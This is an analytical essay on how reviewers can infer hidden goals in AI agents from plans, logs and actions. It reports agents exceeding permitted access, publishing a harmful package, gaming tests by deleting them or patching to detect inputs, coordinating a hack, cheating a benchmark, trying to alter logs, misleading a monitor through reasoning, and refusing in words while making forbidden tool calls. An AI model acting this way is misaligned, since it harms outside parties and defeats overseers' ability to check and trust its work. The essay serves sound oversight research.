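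An agent has several ways to serve a hidden goal without diverging from its plan. It can do so within a step, since "patch the code" covers both a real repair and a patch that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Both runs are N, R, P, V, with perfect fitness and precision. An agent can also choose a plan that allows for the hidden goal, either by keeping the plan vague or by leaving out the step that would expose a defect. For example, if it plans only to read, patch and run the existing tests, it doesn't diverge by failing to write a new one.

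An agent can openly state a harmful plan, such as deleting a failing test, and then carry it out. Anyone who reads the plan can see the intention, but a program that only compares the plan with the log will report a good run.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Something close to this happened in tests of Claude models. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, so the instructions contained little that a conformance check could use. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided within its first 70 actions to publish a harmful software package in a public repository. It carried out this declared plan over more than a thousand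 actions, and doing so caused the harm.

Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, when it regarded them as closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In the September assessment, Anthropic withdraws that reading and writes that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" from the model's statements alone.

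It now identifies two problems. One is biased reasoning, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had earlier called "motivated reasoning". The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

To test for bias, the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated about 1% as real. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody asked the model this question during the incident, and its reasoning didn't address the issue for 27% of the outputs. But it described the other 72% as part of the simulation, and the fresh copies usually judged those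 same outputs to be real.

The investigators then edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points.

| Model | Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | Says it may be real: 11%. Acts: about 45% | Says it may be real: 88%. Acts: about 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | Signs that the target is a real business | Acts: 69% | Acts: 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | Acts: 69% | Acts: 23%, mostly by reading data |
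| Internal research model | "This is real" placed in its own reasoning | Backs off: 5.5% | Backs off: 100% |

The edit made Mythos 5 far more likely to write that the system might be real, but the model acted just as often. A reviewer who took its talk of a simulation as the reason for its behaviour would have expected that behaviour to change. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. Its actions depended on permission much more than on realism, which supports its account. Yet when the investigators asked who had granted the permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

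This pattern looks more like a strong drive to finish the task than a hidden goal of breaking into other people's systems. When a line in a tool's output stated outright that a host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. When the internal research model was allowed to end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its assigned target. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times but couldn't because the command for doing so was broken. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to conceal what the models had done.

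Lost context may also have contributed. A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when three turns came between them. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

The evidence has weaknesses. The reruns began from transcripts already full of bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and language models graded most of the outputs. Mythos 5 may also have had doubts it didn't state. It called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, but for 44 of these, tools that translate a model's internal state into words indicated a real environment. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak. Anthropic was also investigating its own models, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent inquiry.

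An agent's reasoning can persuade a monitor not to flag its actions. A monitor built to catch sabotage and unusual recklessness flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only messages, tool calls and results.

### Better signs, and an awkward test case

If a mismatch is such weak evidence of a hidden goal, a reviewer needs signs that are rarer in ordinary runs. The obvious candidates are departures from the plan that all lean in one direction, recur when the run is repeated, change with the agent's incentives, or go unmentioned in its final report. Wang's poker experiments are a good test of these signs, because Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always erred on the side of caution when it misapplied its betting rule, with no known hidden goal behind the errors.

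The direction of an agent's departures from its plan can't establish a goal. It may reflect a bias or the circumstances of the task. For instance, if a coding agent stops working once the tests pass, its last departure will tend to be one that made them pass, whatever its aim. Direction is stronger evidence of a goal when quite different actions serve the same end. Deleting a test, editing the script that reports results and writing a patch that detects the test have little in common except that each produces a clean report.

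Repeated runs show whether a behaviour is a lasting tendency or an accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, too many to be a freak event. Reruns can also show that good behaviour was accidental. The internal research model originally stopped when it recognised a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. Recurrence alone doesn't show that a tendency is a goal, though, because habits and biases recur just as reliably. Wang's cautious errors, for example, turned up in hand after hand.

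Outsiders rarely have the access that such tests need. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Changing the incentives comes closer to testing for a goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a code library and commit the change, but existing errors in the library blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model disobeyed its instructions by working around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix. When the model was told that someone else was in the same situation, it never recommended leaving the errors alone. The post concludes that the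 model was avoiding work and was not confused about what it should do.

The first of those results is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that was simply unable to do the task could produce it too. Fifty errors are more work than five, but also harder to fix. A cleaner test changes what the agent gains and keeps the difficulty the same. For trace A, the tester could tell the agent that reviewers will read only the patch and will never see the test report. An agent that wanted a clean report would then have no reason to delete the test, while one with a habit of deleting failing tests would probably still delete it. For the poker agent, the tester could change the stakes without changing the odds.

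The investigators also tested whether Kimi would hide its workarounds. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Kimi did not choose a narrower review after a workaround than after honest work. They conclude only that they found no evidence of concealment, since the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood it.

Leaving an action out of the final report is the weakest of these signs of a hidden goal. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, reports mentioned about one action in eleven. At that rate, an ordinary agent would leave out a deletion roughly 91% of the time. Even if every agent with a hidden goal left it out, the omission would raise a 1% estimate that the agent has such a goal to only 1.1%. A false statement, such as "no tests were removed", should be much rarer in ordinary runs. A stated motive isn't conclusive either, because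 the self-preservation sentences in the blackmail experiments had almost no effect on what the models decided.

Tampering with the record is a stronger sign of a hidden goal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved over a week and that they had a universal cheat for the ExploitGym benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, including by trying to alter logs.

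That behaviour consistently works toward one end by many different means, and it includes an attempt to deceive whoever checks the results. This makes it much stronger evidence of a goal of getting a high score than any skipped step could be. It also undermines a basic assumption of the methods in this field. An alignment treats the log as a true record of the run, so an agent that can edit its log can give itself perfect fitness.

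### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A mismatch between an agent's words and its tool calls may seem more damning than a departure from a plan. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured one such mismatch. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, requests for data that the models were not supposed to access, such as patient records. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, yet it had queried the clinical data and exported a document. A run counts as a GAP if it meets three conditions:

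$$\text{GAP} = (\text{final text refuses}) \land (\text{final text contains no private data}) \land (\text{forbidden tool call})$$

All six models produced such runs, and 219 occurred even when the system prompt told the model to verify that each action was authorised. The design implies about 4,500 runs with harmful requests under that prompt, so the rate would be around 5% if the 219 came from all of them.

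The paper describes the refusal and the forbidden call as simultaneous, but the scoring uses the first message after all the tool calls have finished, so the refusal may have come later. An agent could fetch the records, see what they contain, and then decline to pass them on. The access would still do real harm, but such a late refusal requires no hidden goal. In a third of the planned runs, the software also blocked forbidden calls and told the agent so. An agent that tried such a call, was blocked, and wrote "I cannot access this data" would appear to meet all three conditions while accurately reporting what happened.

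Changing the wording of the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. A model pursuing its own aim might respond less to a few added sentences. Cartagena and Teixeira also found that blocking forbidden calls did not make models attempt fewer of them. This result provides little evidence about motive, because an agent learned of the block only after its first attempt had failed.

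Reviewers can use the metric as a warning that a refusal in the final message is not enough evidence to justify skipping the log.

### Estimating a goal from the actions

A more ambitious approach ignores what the agent says and works backwards from what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that would make a set of choices sensible. Let $s_a$ be the situation that action $a$ leads to in the paper's grid world, and $g$ the value the agent seems to place on a situation. The method assumes that better-valued results are more likely choices:

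$$P(a) = \frac{e^{g(s_a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{g(s_{a'})}}$$

It then adjusts $g$ until the formula fits the agent's recorded moves. The researchers also trained probes, small models that read the agent's internal state, to estimate where the agent took itself to be. With both estimates, they could ask how much value the agent gave up by its move, compared with the best move given what it seemed to believe. This loss is the belief-action gap:

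$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[g(s_{a'})] - \mathbb{E}[g(s_a)]$$

The averages cover the squares where the agent might think it is. A large gap means that the agent acted against its own apparent beliefs and values. It could therefore have failed without having the wrong goal, which its actions alone would not reveal. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so reasoning seemed to bring its moves closer to its values.

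Some of that fall may come from how the gap is calculated. After reasoning, the probes' estimate of the agent's position was much vaguer, and their accuracy on positions they had not seen in training dropped from 34.8% to 13.1%. Averaging over many possible squares makes the available moves look more alike, which shrinks the gap even if the agent's choices haven't improved. The total loss, which includes the loss from not knowing the position, fell only from 0.681 to 0.582.

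The inferred values were also poor predictors. On positions held out from the fitting, they correctly predicted the agent's move 45.2% of the time after reasoning and 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The test world had only 142 possible situations and one known objective, while a code repository has vastly more of each. The method also tends to treat consistent mistakes as preferences. If an agent keeps walking into a wall, assigning a higher value to staying put improves the fit. Similarly, a poker agent that repeatedly called when it shouldn't would appear to prefer calling.

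An agent's behavior can be consistent with different combinations of preferences and beliefs. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) studied simulated pedestrians choosing among 24 places. Each pedestrian had its own preferences and beliefs about which places were open. A pedestrian may walk past a nearby place because it dislikes the place or because it thinks the place is closed, and the path is the same in both cases. Likewise, the coding agent may have deleted the test because it wanted a clean report or because it believed the test was outdated.

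Doering and colleagues separate a pedestrian's preferences from their beliefs by comparing their longer history with their recent trips. If someone now avoids a place they used to visit, they probably believe it has closed. The program learned to do this from simulations in which the true preferences and beliefs were known, and Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would be enough. The program also chooses from a fixed list of destinations, whereas a reviewer looking for a hidden goal has no such list, or has one that omits that goal.

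### An audit with a known answer

In most investigations, nobody can check whether the conclusion about a model's goal was correct. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by giving a model a hidden objective and asking others to find it. They first trained the model on documents describing supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One such error was giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. The resulting model tried to get high scores from reward models and did not readily disclose this.

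The model also exploited errors it had only read about and never practised exploiting. This is evidence of a goal rather than a set of habits, because training could have instilled each practised behaviour separately, but a single aim also explains the unpractised ones.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three used unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and tools for reading the model's internal features. The fourth team was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, so it could only talk to the model. A company that uses someone else's agent and has the agent's plans and logs is in roughly the same position.

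Unlike reviewers of real agents, the successful teams knew that the exercise was about finding something wrong, so their starting estimate was far above 1%. The model was also a chatbot that answered single requests, so the study doesn't show how such an aim would look over a long run. But chocolate in a recipe gives some idea of the difficulty. If the plan is to list the ingredients and then describe the method, a recipe with chocolate in it follows the plan exactly, and the chocolate looks significant only when someone compares the recipe with a dozen others.
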